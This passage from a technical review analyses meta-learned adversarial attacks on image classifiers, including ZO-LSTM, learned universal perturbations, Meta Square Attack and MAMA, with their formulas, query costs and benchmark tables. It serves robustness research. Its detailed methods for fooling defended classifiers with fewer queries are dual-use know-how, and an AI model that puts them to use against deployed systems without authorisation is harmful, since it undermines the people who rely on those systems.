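$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\, f(x_t) + \lambda\,\|\Sigma_t - I\|^2$$

The weight $t$ gives later steps more importance, as in Xiong and Hsieh's attacker, and $\lambda$ is 0.005. Ruan and colleagues first trained the UpdateRNN with equal variances, then froze it and trained the QueryRNN, because this was more stable than training the two networks together. Each run had 200 steps, unrolled 20 at a time.

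Backpropagation has to pass through the random choice of directions to reach the QueryRNN, so Ruan and colleagues draw a vector $z$ with equal variances and set $u = \Sigma^{1/2} z$. For a fixed $z$, the direction $u$ is a differentiable function of $\Sigma$.

Meta-training also needs the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the image, which is the very thing a black-box attacker lacks. Ruan and colleagues offer two ways to get it. One is to assume access to true gradients during meta-training only. The other is to estimate the gradient one coordinate at a time, measuring on both sides of each colour value:

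$$\hat g = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x+r e_k)-f(x-r e_k)}{2r}\,e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the direction that changes only coordinate $k$. Once meta-training ends, the attack itself uses only the cheaper random directions.

Both options weaken the case for ZO-LSTM as a black-box attack, because the experiments attacked the same classifier that was used in meta-training. An attacker with true gradients for that classifier could have run PGD instead. The coordinate-wise estimate doesn't need true gradients, but it takes 6,144 queries per gradient on CIFAR-10. With one gradient per step, a run of 200 steps needs about 1.2 million queries, and one pass over 100 training images needs about 123 million. Ruan and colleagues note that these queries can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce their number. An attacker who can't make that many queries would have to meta-train on a different model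 and hope that the learned rule also works on the target.

### Attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ruan and colleagues attacked two ordinary, undefended classifiers, one with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and one with 82.7% on CIFAR-10. For each dataset they picked 100 correctly classified images for meta-training and another 100 for testing. The attack minimises

$$f(x) = \max\left\{z_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x),\; 0\right\} + c\,\|x - x_0\|_1$$

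where $z_i$ is the logarithm of the probability for label $i$ and $x_0$ is the original image. The first term reaches zero as soon as another label catches up with the correct one. The second adds up the changes to all colour values, with $c = 0.1$ on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. There is no fixed limit $\epsilon$ as there is for PGD, so a low final loss means a small perturbation that succeeds or comes close.

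The baselines were ZO-SGD, ZO-signSGD and ZO-ADAM. Every attack used the same starting points and the same number of directions per step, 20 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Ruan and colleagues tuned each baseline's learning rate, first over six powers of ten and then more finely, and tried several values of ZO-ADAM's two decay factors. This was more tuning than the baselines got in the 2016 experiments.

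On average over 10 runs on each of the 100 test images, ZO-LSTM reduced the loss faster than all three baselines and finished with a lower loss on both datasets. Ruan and colleagues plot loss against steps but don't tabulate success rates or the number of queries to the first success. The curves are good evidence that the learned rule makes better use of noisy gradient estimates on images like those in its meta-training. They don't show how well it would attack a defended classifier, or how it compares with attacks that never estimate a gradient, such as random search.

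In a second experiment, the optimisers trained a simple classifier with 100 parameters on synthetic data, again without gradients. ZO-LSTM, meta-trained on 90 such datasets, beat the same baselines on 10 new ones. It still beat ZO-SGD when the number of directions, the batch size or the number of parameters changed.

### Which network helps?

Removing either network from ZO-LSTM made it slower or raised its final loss. The QueryRNN helped less on the synthetic task than in the attacks. Ruan and colleagues suspect this is because the gradients in the synthetic task point in more random directions, leaving no important region for the QueryRNN to find.

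On MNIST, the gradient estimates had a higher cosine similarity to the true gradient with the QueryRNN than without it, and the advantage grew with the number of directions. Another test varied the perturbation's size from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 values. Plain ZO-SGD needed many more steps for its first success at larger sizes. Adding the QueryRNN reduced the number of steps at every size, and most of all at the largest, which is what one would expect if it works by narrowing the search.

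For one image of the digit 1, the average variances looked much like the final perturbation. They also resembled the perturbation that ZO-LSTM produced without QueryRNN, so QueryRNN had not merely steered the attack towards an arbitrary region.

Hand-designed alternatives did less well. Guided evolutionary strategies, which mix ordinary random directions with directions taken from recent estimates, sped up the attack on MNIST much less than the QueryRNN did and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. ZO-SZVR-G, a variance-reduction method, computes an estimate from 100 directions every ten steps and uses it to correct the estimates made from fewer directions in between. It converged in fewer steps than ZO-SGD, but to a higher loss and with far more queries.

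The UpdateRNN seems to have learned to smooth out noise in the gradient estimates, much as ZO-ADAM would. When Ruan and colleagues followed one pixel through an attack, the UpdateRNN's updates to that pixel were smoother than the estimates.

### The number of queries

With 50 directions and one base evaluation, each step on CIFAR-10 takes 51 queries. An attack of 200 steps, the length used in meta-training, therefore takes $51 \times 200 = 10{,}200$ queries per image. On MNIST, with 20 directions, it takes 4,200. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop as soon as the model outputs one.

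With 10,200 queries, an attacker could also compute three nearly exact CIFAR-10 gradients one coordinate at a time. Two hundred poor estimates may well be more useful, but the baselines don't include this comparison. Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, is normally limited to 5,000 queries per image, about half as many.

### Learned sampling for language models

In *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea behind the QueryRNN to adapting large language models to new tasks. Gradients are available for meta-training in this setting because the user owns the model and avoids backpropagation only to save memory. A separate variance for each of billions of weights would undo that saving, so their method learns one variance per block of weights, such as a single matrix. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has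 only 291 blocks.

For each block of weights, a small network predicts the sampling variance from the weights' mean and variance, the previous sampling variance and the latest losses. The update is plain ZO-SGD. The method reached a lower training loss than the strongest hand-designed zeroth-order baseline in 23 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. Its meta-loss covers only the next step, which could in principle cause the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found in learning-rate schedules. However, Zhang and colleagues fix the total variance, so the networks can't simply learn to take smaller and smaller steps.

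### One perturbation for many images

Once an attacker has computed a universal perturbation (one pattern for many images), adding it to a new image takes no further queries. But it is hard to make the perturbation work on images other than those used to compute it. In *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhao, Ram and colleagues used PGD to compute 1,000 universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, each from only four images. The perturbations fooled the classifier on all of the images used to compute them, but on fewer than 30% of other images from the same classes.

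They treat this as a learning problem with very small tasks. In each task, the attacker computes the perturbation from four images, two from each of two classes. The task's success rate is measured on four unseen images, also two from each class.

MAML is a natural candidate because it would learn an initial perturbation that, after a few gradient steps on the seen images, also works on the unseen images. But an MNIST perturbation has $28 \times 28 = 784$ values and a CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072, so the two can't share a starting point. A coordinate-wise LSTM avoids this problem because it learns a rule for updating individual values instead of learning the values themselves.

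The learned fine-tuner of Zhao and colleagues is such an LSTM, with one layer of 10 units, and in their experiments it receives the same kind of estimated gradients as ZO-LSTM. Write $v_k$ for the perturbation after $k$ steps, starting from a random one. The updates use only the seen images, while the meta-loss uses only the unseen ones:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - m_\phi\left(\hat g(v_k;\ \text{seen}),\, h_k\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f(v_k;\ \text{unseen})\right]$$

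An ordinary learned optimiser would use the seen images in both places, and meta-training would reward it for fooling the classifier on those four images as quickly as possible. Once the classifier gets an image wrong, the attack loss for that image drops to zero and only a penalty on the size of the perturbation remains. Training on the seen images alone therefore favours a rule that stops at the first success and shrinks the perturbation. A perturbation that only just fools the seen images may fail on others, so training on unseen images favours a rule that keeps going. This plausibly explains why the change helps, though the experiments don't test it.

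Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the two meta-gradients can differ:

$$\sqrt{2}\,G\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{seen}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

$G$ limits the size of the gradients and $\sigma$ measures how much they vary between images. With four images in each set the bound is $G\sigma$, and with 400 in each it is a tenth of that. The paper uses this bound to explain why the choice matters with few images. However, an upper bound only allows a large difference. The evidence that one exists, and that it favours the unseen images, comes from the experiments.

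Using estimated gradients avoids second derivatives in meta-training. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimate contains only function values, so differentiating it takes only first derivatives of the loss. Meta-training with true gradients involves second derivatives, which Andrychowicz and colleagues dropped in 2016.

### Results on familiar datasets

In the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues meta-trained on tasks from both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested on 100 new tasks from each. The classifiers were small convolutional networks without defences. Since MAML can't mix the two datasets, they gave it a separate starting point for each. To give the ordinary learned optimiser the same meta-training data, they added the unseen images to its seen ones. The table gives the percentage success rate on unseen images after 100 steps and the number of steps needed to reach 100%.

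| Method | MNIST, success | MNIST, steps | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, one start per dataset | 75 | 137 | 96 | 88 |
| Ordinary learned optimiser | 77 | 125 | 95 | 72 |
| Learned fine-tuner | 100 | 92 | 100 | 55 |

The learned fine-tuner needed about a quarter fewer steps than the ordinary learned optimiser on both datasets, and its perturbations were about 10% smaller on MNIST and 9% smaller on CIFAR-10. The 37% speed-up in the paper's abstract is relative to MAML on CIFAR-10 and is the largest in the comparison.

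All three methods eventually fooled the classifiers on every unseen image. In a separate test on MNIST tasks only, they all reached 100% success within 200 steps, compared with 50% for PGD and 63% for a method that builds universal perturbations from the network's internal derivatives. The fine-tuner itself adds speed, but most of the gain over PGD therefore comes from meta-training on tasks with unseen images or additional data, and any of the three methods provides that gain.

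That contribution also depends on how many meta-training tasks are available. The figures in the table match runs in the paper's appendix with 500 tasks per dataset. With 1,000, the gap almost disappeared on MNIST, where MAML needed 78 steps and the fine-tuner 75, but remained substantial on CIFAR-10, where MAML needed 71 and the fine-tuner 52. With only 100, the fine-tuner was clearly ahead on both datasets, and on MNIST it needed 98 steps to MAML's 142. A learned rule may need fewer tasks than a learned starting point because it has a few hundred weights to fit, while the starting point has one value per pixel. None of the methods compared here learns both a rule and a starting point.

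Zhao and colleagues report the number of steps, not queries. Each evaluation of the loss takes four queries, one for each seen image. If the fine-tuner used 20 directions per step, as ZO-LSTM does in its attack on MNIST, its 92 steps would take 7,728 queries.

These perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense. Each has to work on just two classes, so it can succeed by making the classifier mistake both for a third. A perturbation meant for all ten classes would also have to fool the classifier on images of that third class. Each task has only four unseen images, so its success rate must be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. MAML's 75% on MNIST has a reported spread of zero, which would be surprising for an average over 100 such tasks. Differences of a few points between methods therefore deserve little weight.

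## Can a small learned controller improve a random-search attack?

On CIFAR-10, ZO-LSTM uses about 50 queries to make a rough gradient estimate before each step. Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, uses one query per step and does not estimate a gradient. How quickly it succeeds depends on the random changes it tries, and in 2021 three researchers trained two very small networks to choose those changes.

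### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack that changes one square of the image at a time. Each colour value always moves by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so with three colour channels there are eight possible colours for a square, including black (all three values down), white (all three up) and blue (only the blue value up).

The attack starts from random vertical stripes. At each step it takes a square's width from a schedule, then draws the square's position and one of the eight colours uniformly at random. It replaces the perturbation inside the square with that colour and queries the model. It keeps the new perturbation if the loss is higher than before. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks are particularly vulnerable to them.

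The schedule sets the fraction $p$ of the image that a square covers. By default $p$ starts at 0.3 and halves after 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the query budget. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, the squares shrink from 18 pixels wide to a single pixel. Large squares set the coarse pattern of the perturbation, then small ones adjust the details. A randomly chosen small square is unlikely to be useful, since a square 3 pixels wide has 900 possible positions and eight possible colours, or 7,200 combinations.

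AutoAttack uses a different schedule. It starts at $p = 0.8$ and runs for 5,000 queries, but halves $p$ at the points meant for a run of 10,000, so its squares are still about 4 pixels wide at the end. The two schedules differ most when the budget is small. After 150 queries of a 500-query attack, the squares are 3 pixels wide under the original schedule and 14 pixels wide under AutoAttack's. Neither schedule depends on whether recent squares have raised the loss.

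### Controllers for size and colour

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces Square Attack's fixed schedule and uniform choice of colours with two learned controllers. The new version, Meta Square Attack, keeps the stripes, the random positions and the rule for accepting a square.

The size controller receives two numbers. One is $\log_2(t/5000 + 1)$, where $t$ is the number of queries so far, which rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries. The other is a running success rate:

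$$R^t = \gamma R^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r^t}{0.25}, \qquad R^0 = 1$$

Here $r^t$ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 1.0, a failure lowers $R$ to $0.9 \times 1.0 = 0.9$, and a success raises it to $0.9 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.3$. If one square in four succeeds, $R$ stays at 1 on average. Ten failures in a row would lower it from 1 to 0.35.

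The controller is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 10 units and about 150 weights. Its output sets the square's width on a scale from one pixel to the largest square that fits in the image, so the same network can run on images of any size.

The colour controller has the same two hidden layers and runs once for each of the eight colours, with shared weights. Each colour has its own success rate, which changes only when the attack tries that colour. The eight outputs become probabilities, with a fixed minimum that keeps every colour in use. The controller resembles the coordinate-wise design of 2016, except that a hand-designed running average replaces the LSTM's learned memory. The network receives only how well a colour has been doing, not which colour it is, so it can't memorise that white usually works.

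These controllers are also safer than most learned optimisers. A badly trained controller wastes queries, but it can't lower the loss, because the attack discards every square that would.

### Meta-training one square at a time

Let $\xi^t$ be the perturbation after $t$ steps and $\delta^{t+1}$ the change that the next square would make. Leaving out the projection, meta-training maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max\left\{L(\xi^t+\delta^{t+1}) - L(\xi^t),\; 0\right\}$$

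averaged over images, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. Like the meta-loss that Chen, Hoffman and colleagues used for optimisers without gradients, it rewards only improvements. The attack accepts exactly those squares that give a positive term, so the sum is the total rise in the loss from the first perturbation to the last.

The exact gradient of this sum would have to trace how each square affects all the later ones. Over hundreds or thousands of random draws and yes-or-no decisions, it would be extremely noisy and might also explode or vanish. Yatsura and colleagues therefore treat $\xi^t$ as a constant when they differentiate each term:

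$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\nabla_\phi\, L(\xi^t+\delta^{t+1}) \quad\text{with}\quad \nabla_\phi\,\xi^t = 0$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of both controllers. Each square gets credit for its own immediate effect and nothing else. This is truncated unrolling with a stretch of one step.

The greedy gradient can favour the wrong choice when squares interact. Suppose one square raises the loss by 0.10 and allows a further gain of only 0.02, while another raises it by 0.06 and allows a further gain of 0.12. The second gives a larger total, 0.18 instead of 0.12, but the greedy gradient favours the first. It also doesn't train the controller to explore, because trying a rarely used colour may reveal that it works well, but that information helps only in later steps. Exploration comes instead from the fixed minimum probability for each colour, which is set by hand.

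Short horizons made learned step sizes shrink too early in Wu and colleagues' noisy quadratics. That result does not carry over directly to Square Attack, which never accepts a worse perturbation, and an ordinary classifier returns the same scores for the same input. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that their method works reasonably well in practice. They do not test longer horizons, so it is unknown how much the short horizon weakens the attack.

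Two discrete choices would still block the gradient. One is the square's width, which must be a whole number of pixels in the actual attack, so 4.5 becomes 4. A tiny change in the controller's output usually doesn't change the width used. To make the loss change smoothly with the width, the squares have soft edges during meta-training only. For a width of 4.5, the central 3-by-3 block takes the new colour completely. The 12 pixels along its sides become a mix of 75% new colour and 25% old, and the four corner pixels take $0.75^2$, or about 56%, of the new colour. The total is $9 + 12 \times 0.75 + 4 \times 0.5625 = 20.25$ pixels, which is $4.5^2$. A width of 4.6 gives the border pixels slightly more of the new colour.

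Colours need a different method, because there is no natural way to move gradually from "blue" to "white" in a random draw. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise $G_i$ to the score $a_i$ of each colour and picks the colour with the highest total:

$$\text{chosen colour} = \arg\max_i\,(a_i + G_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{(a_i+G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j+G_j)/\tau}}$$

Because the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each colour with the intended probability. The attack uses the single chosen colour, but backpropagation treats it as a blend of all eight with weights $w_i$, where $\tau$ controls how even the weights are. Meta-training can then estimate whether a little more white or a little less blue would have raised the loss. The approximation is similar to the straight-through estimator in MAMA.

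### One classifier and a thousand images

Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers together against a single CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet18 adversarially trained with 20-step PGD. They trained the controllers on 1,000 images from the test set, running the attack for 1,000 queries on each, and kept a different 1,000 images for evaluation. Ten passes over the training images in batches of 100 gave 100 controller updates, and the meta-loss was close to its lowest value after two passes.

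So few updates can be enough because there are only about 300 weights to fit, and each update averages the effects of roughly 100,000 squares. Meta-training takes about 10 million queries in total and requires the classifier's gradients. However, the attacker supplies this classifier and can train it with little compute, so needing gradients is less of a problem than it was for ZO-LSTM. The controllers need only scores when they attack a different model.

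During meta-training, the attack runs for all 1,000 queries even after the classifier misclassifies an image, because dropping the image would make the meta-loss jump. Meta-training therefore rewards raising the loss further on images that are already misclassified, which does not help an attacker. Even so, robust accuracy on the training images followed the meta-loss reasonably well.

### What each controller contributes

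The main ablation combines three ways of choosing sizes with two ways of choosing colours. Each combination is used to attack a robust WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent after different numbers of queries, averaged over five runs. Lower figures mean a stronger attack, and the standard errors are all below 0.2.

| Size | Colour | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
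|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Uniform | 80.6 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| AutoAttack schedule | Uniform | 80.0 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| AutoAttack schedule | Learned | 79.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

The size controller provides nearly all of the improvement at small budgets. With uniform colours, it beats the better of the two fixed schedules by 3.1 points at 500 queries and 3.0 at 1,000. The lead shrinks to 1.0 at 2,500 queries and disappears at 5,000. The colour controller adds nothing at 500 queries but lowers robust accuracy by another 0.8 points at 2,500. At 5,000 queries, the original schedule with learned colours does as well as the full method.

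The appendix has similar figures for 16 CIFAR-10 defences, including this one. On average, the colour controller lowers robust accuracy by 0.2 points at 500 queries and by 0.5 or 0.6 at the larger budgets. At 5,000 queries, the size controller without the colour controller does slightly worse than the original schedule on 13 of the 16 defences, so the whole average gain at that budget comes from the colour controller.

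These comparisons do not show how much of the size controller's gain comes from feedback. A network that received only the number of queries could learn a better fixed schedule than either hand-designed one, but the ablation does not include such a network. The hand-designed schedules have room for improvement, at least at 500 queries, where the original shrinks its squares to 9 pixels after three queries.

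A simple formula that uses feedback is also missing. Evolution strategies have long used the one-fifth success rule, which lengthens the search steps when more than a fifth of recent trials succeed and shortens them otherwise. Applying that rule to the width of the squares would need no meta-training, and comparing it with the network would show whether the network has learned anything better.

### What the controllers learned

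To see how the size controller responds to feedback, Yatsura and colleagues replaced the classifier with an artificial process in which every square succeeds with the same fixed probability. The squares shrank over time, as in the hand-designed schedules, but more slowly when the success probability was higher. This is sensible, because if large squares still often raise the loss, the coarse pattern can be improved further and there is little need to refine details yet.

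In a harder test, the controller had to follow a hidden target width. Squares no wider than the target succeeded with probability 0.4 and wider ones with probability 0.1, which would give average values of $R$ of 1.6 and 0.4. The controller followed the targets reasonably well, even when they stayed constant or fell in a straight line, unlike anything in meta-training. It had therefore learned to use feedback and not only to copy a schedule. However, success rates on real images probably don't change so abruptly with square size.

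The colour controller came to select black and white more often than the other colours. In attacks on one of the defences, using 500 images and 2,500 queries per image, it selected black and white with a probability of about 0.18 each, compared with 0.125 for a uniform choice. Blue and yellow stayed near 0.125, which leaves about 0.10 for each of the other four colours. The controller receives only success rates, so this bias must have arisen during the attacks, and another classifier could produce a different one. Black and white squares change brightness without favouring any colour channel, so the classifier may have been more sensitive to brightness than to hue.

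### Small query budgets

Feedback should help most when queries are scarce. In a short attack, many images remain correctly classified only because the attacker ran out of queries, so wasting queries on poorly sized squares does more harm. Even a poor schedule eventually finds most of the squares that help if the attack is long enough. In the ablation, the learned controllers reached 76.9% with 500 queries, about the same as the original schedule with 1,000.

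Feedback on size also arrives quickly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the running success rate mostly reflects the last 10 or 20 squares. But each colour gets only about one query in eight, or about 60 in a 500-query attack, which may be why the colour controller helps so little at that budget.

The controllers' advantage may also fade at 5,000 queries because meta-training stopped at 1,000. Their time input is 0.26 at 1,000 queries and 1 at 5,000, so for the last four fifths of a 5,000-query attack it takes values that never occurred in meta-training. Meta-training with 5,000 queries would help to show how much of the fading comes from this and how much from feedback being less useful in long attacks.

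Better choices of size and colour don't overcome the limits of random search either. RobustBench lists the ablation's classifier at 62.76% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, which includes gradient attacks. The best random search in the table left it at 67.2% after 5,000 queries, though this was measured on a tenth of the test images.

### Random search since 2021

Later researchers seem to have taken little notice of the learned controllers. Plain Square Attack remains the usual baseline, and several newer methods change its rules by hand. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, describes Square Attack as state of the art and adapts it to models that return only their top few predictions. The adapted attack starts from an image of the target class and moves gradually towards the original image. A threshold on the loss determines when it moves closer, and the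 threshold halves after 10 iterations without success.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) tests a defence against several variants of Square Attack that sometimes accept a worse perturbation. One uses simulated annealing, which becomes less likely to accept worse changes as a "temperature" falls. The temperature starts at 25, falls by 0.3% per iteration, and returns to 25 after 20 iterations without an accepted change. Like Meta Square Attack, these rules respond to recent success, but they use hand-chosen constants. They also change the acceptance rule, which Yatsura and colleagues did not.

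Other work has replaced the squares or the search. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) adds random squares to a group of candidate perturbations instead of a single one. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with connected areas of similar colour, which follow the shapes in the image. It starts with the whole image and moves on to smaller and smaller areas, reversing the sign of the perturbation in one area at a time. On 19 ImageNet classifiers, its success rate after 1,000 queries was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best of four earlier attacks, including Square Attack. Yatsura and colleagues had suggested learning shapes other than squares, but Superpixel Attack gets its shapes from a standard image-processing algorithm.

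Oe and colleagues did not test Meta Square Attack, and comparing results across the two papers is risky. Both attacked the same robust ImageNet ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries and a limit of 4/255. Superpixel Attack left 38.0% of images correctly classified, and Meta Square Attack left 41.7%. But plain Square Attack left 41.3% in Oe and colleagues' paper and 48.1% in the Meta Square Attack paper, or 43.5% there with AutoAttack's schedule. The baseline's settings evidently matter as much as the improvements either paper reports.

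*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) instead learns during the attack, training a new pair of models for every image. The critic, a network with six hidden units, predicts how well a perturbation will work. The actor is a normal distribution with a mean and a spread for each colour value, from which the attack draws its perturbations. After each query, the method uses the results so far to update the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times, doing more computation in order to make fewer queries.

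On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this attack needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack, and both fooled the classifier on every image. Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that type of classifier, but with nearly the same settings it also needed 22.5% fewer queries than Square Attack on an ImageNet vision transformer. These results do not show whether it would beat Meta Square Attack, whose CIFAR-10 tests used defended classifiers that require far more queries. Krone and colleagues see a separate training phase as a departure from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to attack each image independently with few queries. If others share that view, it may partly explain why the learned controllers have been used so little.

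Defences that alter a model's scores could be a particular problem for a controller that relies on feedback. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the scores by a random factor, so the loss can appear to rise or fall when a new square has made no real difference. Raising Square Attack's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased its success rate against this defence by only about 2%. The same false comparisons would distort Meta Square Attack's running success rate, so its controllers would adjust size and colour in response to noise. An attacker can average the scores over repeated queries, but at 10 queries per square, a budget of 5,000 queries would cover only 500 squares.

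## How far do learned attack rules transfer?

Transfer in adversarial attacks usually means perturbation transfer, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model, adds it to the image and hopes that it also fools the target. This needs no access to the target. In rule transfer, the attacker instead keeps a trained optimiser or controller and runs it afresh on each new target. The attacker still needs the access that the rule uses, which is gradients for the Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) and label scores for ZO-LSTM, the learned fine-tuner and Meta Square Attack.

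A learned attack rule can transfer between classifiers even when the perturbations it finds do not. If two classifiers rely on different parts of an image, a perturbation computed on one may have no effect on the other, but the rule that found it may work equally well on both. Yatsura and colleagues point out that perturbations transfer far less efficiently when the substitute and target classifiers are dissimilar.

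### Meta-learning without a learned rule

Some attacks borrow the vocabulary of meta-learning but aim at perturbation transfer. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, start from a collection of models that the attacker can read. At each iteration $i$, their attack picks several of these models at random and holds one back. It attacks the others together for $K$ steps, moving from the current image $x_i$ to a temporary image $x_{i,K}$. Then it computes the held-back model's gradient at the temporary image and applies that step to the original one. In the basic version, this gives

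$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L_{\text{held}}(x_{i,K})\right)$$

where $L_{\text{held}}$ is the held-back model's loss and $\beta$ is a step size. Suppose the temporary steps raise a pixel by 2 units, and the held-back model's gradient there is negative. With $\beta = 1$, the pixel ends the iteration 1 unit lower than it began, because the attack discards the temporary rise.

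For a single temporary step of size $\alpha$, Yuan and colleagues explain the method with the approximation

$$L_{\text{held}}(x) + \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{others}}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{held}}(x)$$

The second term favours images where the models' gradients agree, and a direction that works on several known models is more likely to work on an unknown one. MAMA's training objective contains the same kind of term, but its gradients are taken with respect to the weights of an LSTM, which the attacker can reuse. Here the gradients are taken with respect to the pixels of one image, so the attacker must repeat the whole procedure for each new image. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as only inspired by meta-learning, since it trains no additional model.

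One study combined a learned attack rule with TI-DIM, a hand-designed attack that randomly resizes the image and smooths the gradient. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, which must produce one particular wrong label, the success rate rose by 28.52% against six black-box models and by 27.67% against ten white-box ones. Since the two increases are nearly equal, most of the improvement seems to come from a stronger attack in general, and little from a smaller gap in success rate between white-box and black-box models.

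*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) applies a similar idea to a single substitute model. Each task combines random resizing and padding of the image with random changes to backpropagation through the model. The method again produces a perturbation rather than a reusable rule.

### Rule transfer by type of change

The other results in this section concern rule transfer. In the table, BMA is the basic version of MAMA, which Yang and colleagues meta-trained on a single defence. ODI is the hand-designed method for choosing diverse starting points. Gains are percentage-point reductions in robust accuracy.

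| What changes | Rule | Adapted first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | BMA | No | 1,000 training images work about as well as 10,000 |
| Steps, from 20 to 100 | BMA | No | Stays ahead of hand-designed update rules |
| Queries, from 1,000 to 5,000 | Meta Square Attack | No | Mean gain falls from 3.87 to 0.38 |
| Target model | MAMA | No | Mean gain of 0.12 over ODI alone on eight defences |
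| Target model | Meta Square Attack | No | Mean gain of 4.29 on 16 defences at 500 queries |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 or ImageNet | MAMA | No | Gains of 0.00 to 0.05 over AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 or ImageNet | Meta Square Attack | No | Gains of 0.1 to 4.9 on four robust classifiers |
| MNIST to CIFAR-10 | ZO-LSTM | Rescaled and fine-tuned | About as good as meta-training on CIFAR-10 |
| MNIST to CIFAR-10 | Learned fine-tuner | No | About 50% success |
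| Norm | Meta Square Attack, size controller | No | Worse than a fixed schedule at 5,000 queries |
| Norm | Meta Square Attack, size controller | Retrained | 0.9 better than that schedule at 5,000 queries |

The dataset rows combine several changes, because a new dataset also comes with a new classifier and often has more labels or larger images.

### New images and longer runs

Yang and colleagues meta-trained BMA on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and then attacked the whole test set. The number of training images made little difference on any of four defences. With 1,000 training images, nine tenths of the attacked images had not been used in training, which is good evidence that the rule doesn't depend on being trained on the images it attacks. This kind of transfer should be easy for a coordinate-wise rule, because each image provides 3,072 sequences of gradients,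 one per colour value, so even 1,000 images provide about three million.

Rules meta-trained on 20 steps also stayed ahead of the hand-designed ones in runs of up to 100 steps. Learned optimisers for network training often diverge in runs much longer than those they were trained on, but an attack's projection step prevents this. The advantage can still shrink as runs get longer. In a test with an automatic step size and the DLR loss from AutoAttack, the learned rule's gain over the hand-designed one, averaged across four defences, was about 0.35 points after 20 steps and 0.22 after 100.

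### MAMA on new defences

To test transfer between defences, Yang and colleagues meta-trained on four defended classifiers and attacked others. One target was Pre-Training, a defence that starts adversarial training from a network already trained on other data. MAMA reduced its robust accuracy to 56.74%. An LSTM trained on the four defences as an ensemble, without splitting them into two groups, reduced it to 56.81%, and the best LSTM trained on a single defence reduced it to 56.84%. MAMA's advantage over the ensemble was therefore seven images out of 10,000. Across two different sets of training defences and four targets, this advantage ranged from four to seven images.

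A comparison with plain PGD makes this result look weaker. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with the same number of steps and the same step size, PGD left Pre-Training at 56.77%, and an LSTM meta-trained on Pre-Training itself left 56.63%. The specialised rule thus gained 0.14 points over PGD, while MAMA kept only 0.03 of that gain, and the two simpler methods did slightly worse than PGD. On FastAT, a defence that uses a cheaper form of adversarial training, the specialised rule gained 0.15 points and MAMA at most 0.01. (This assumes that both experiments used the margin loss. The paper states this only for the earlier one, but PGD with either of the other two losses it tried left Pre-Training at about 57.9%, which doesn't fit.)

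The figure of 56.74% also slightly overstates how well the learned attack transfers, because Yang and colleagues used Pre-Training to choose the weight for the meta-test objective and the way to split the four defences. The settings they rejected left accuracy between 56.76% and 56.80%, and most of these are no better than PGD.

MAMA transferred much better in the main comparison, where it and ODI alone both ran for 100 steps with 20 restarts. On the eight defences it had not trained on, MAMA beat ODI alone by an average of 0.12 points, the same average margin as on the four it had trained on. On each of the eight, it also came within 0.03 points of an LSTM meta-trained on that defence.

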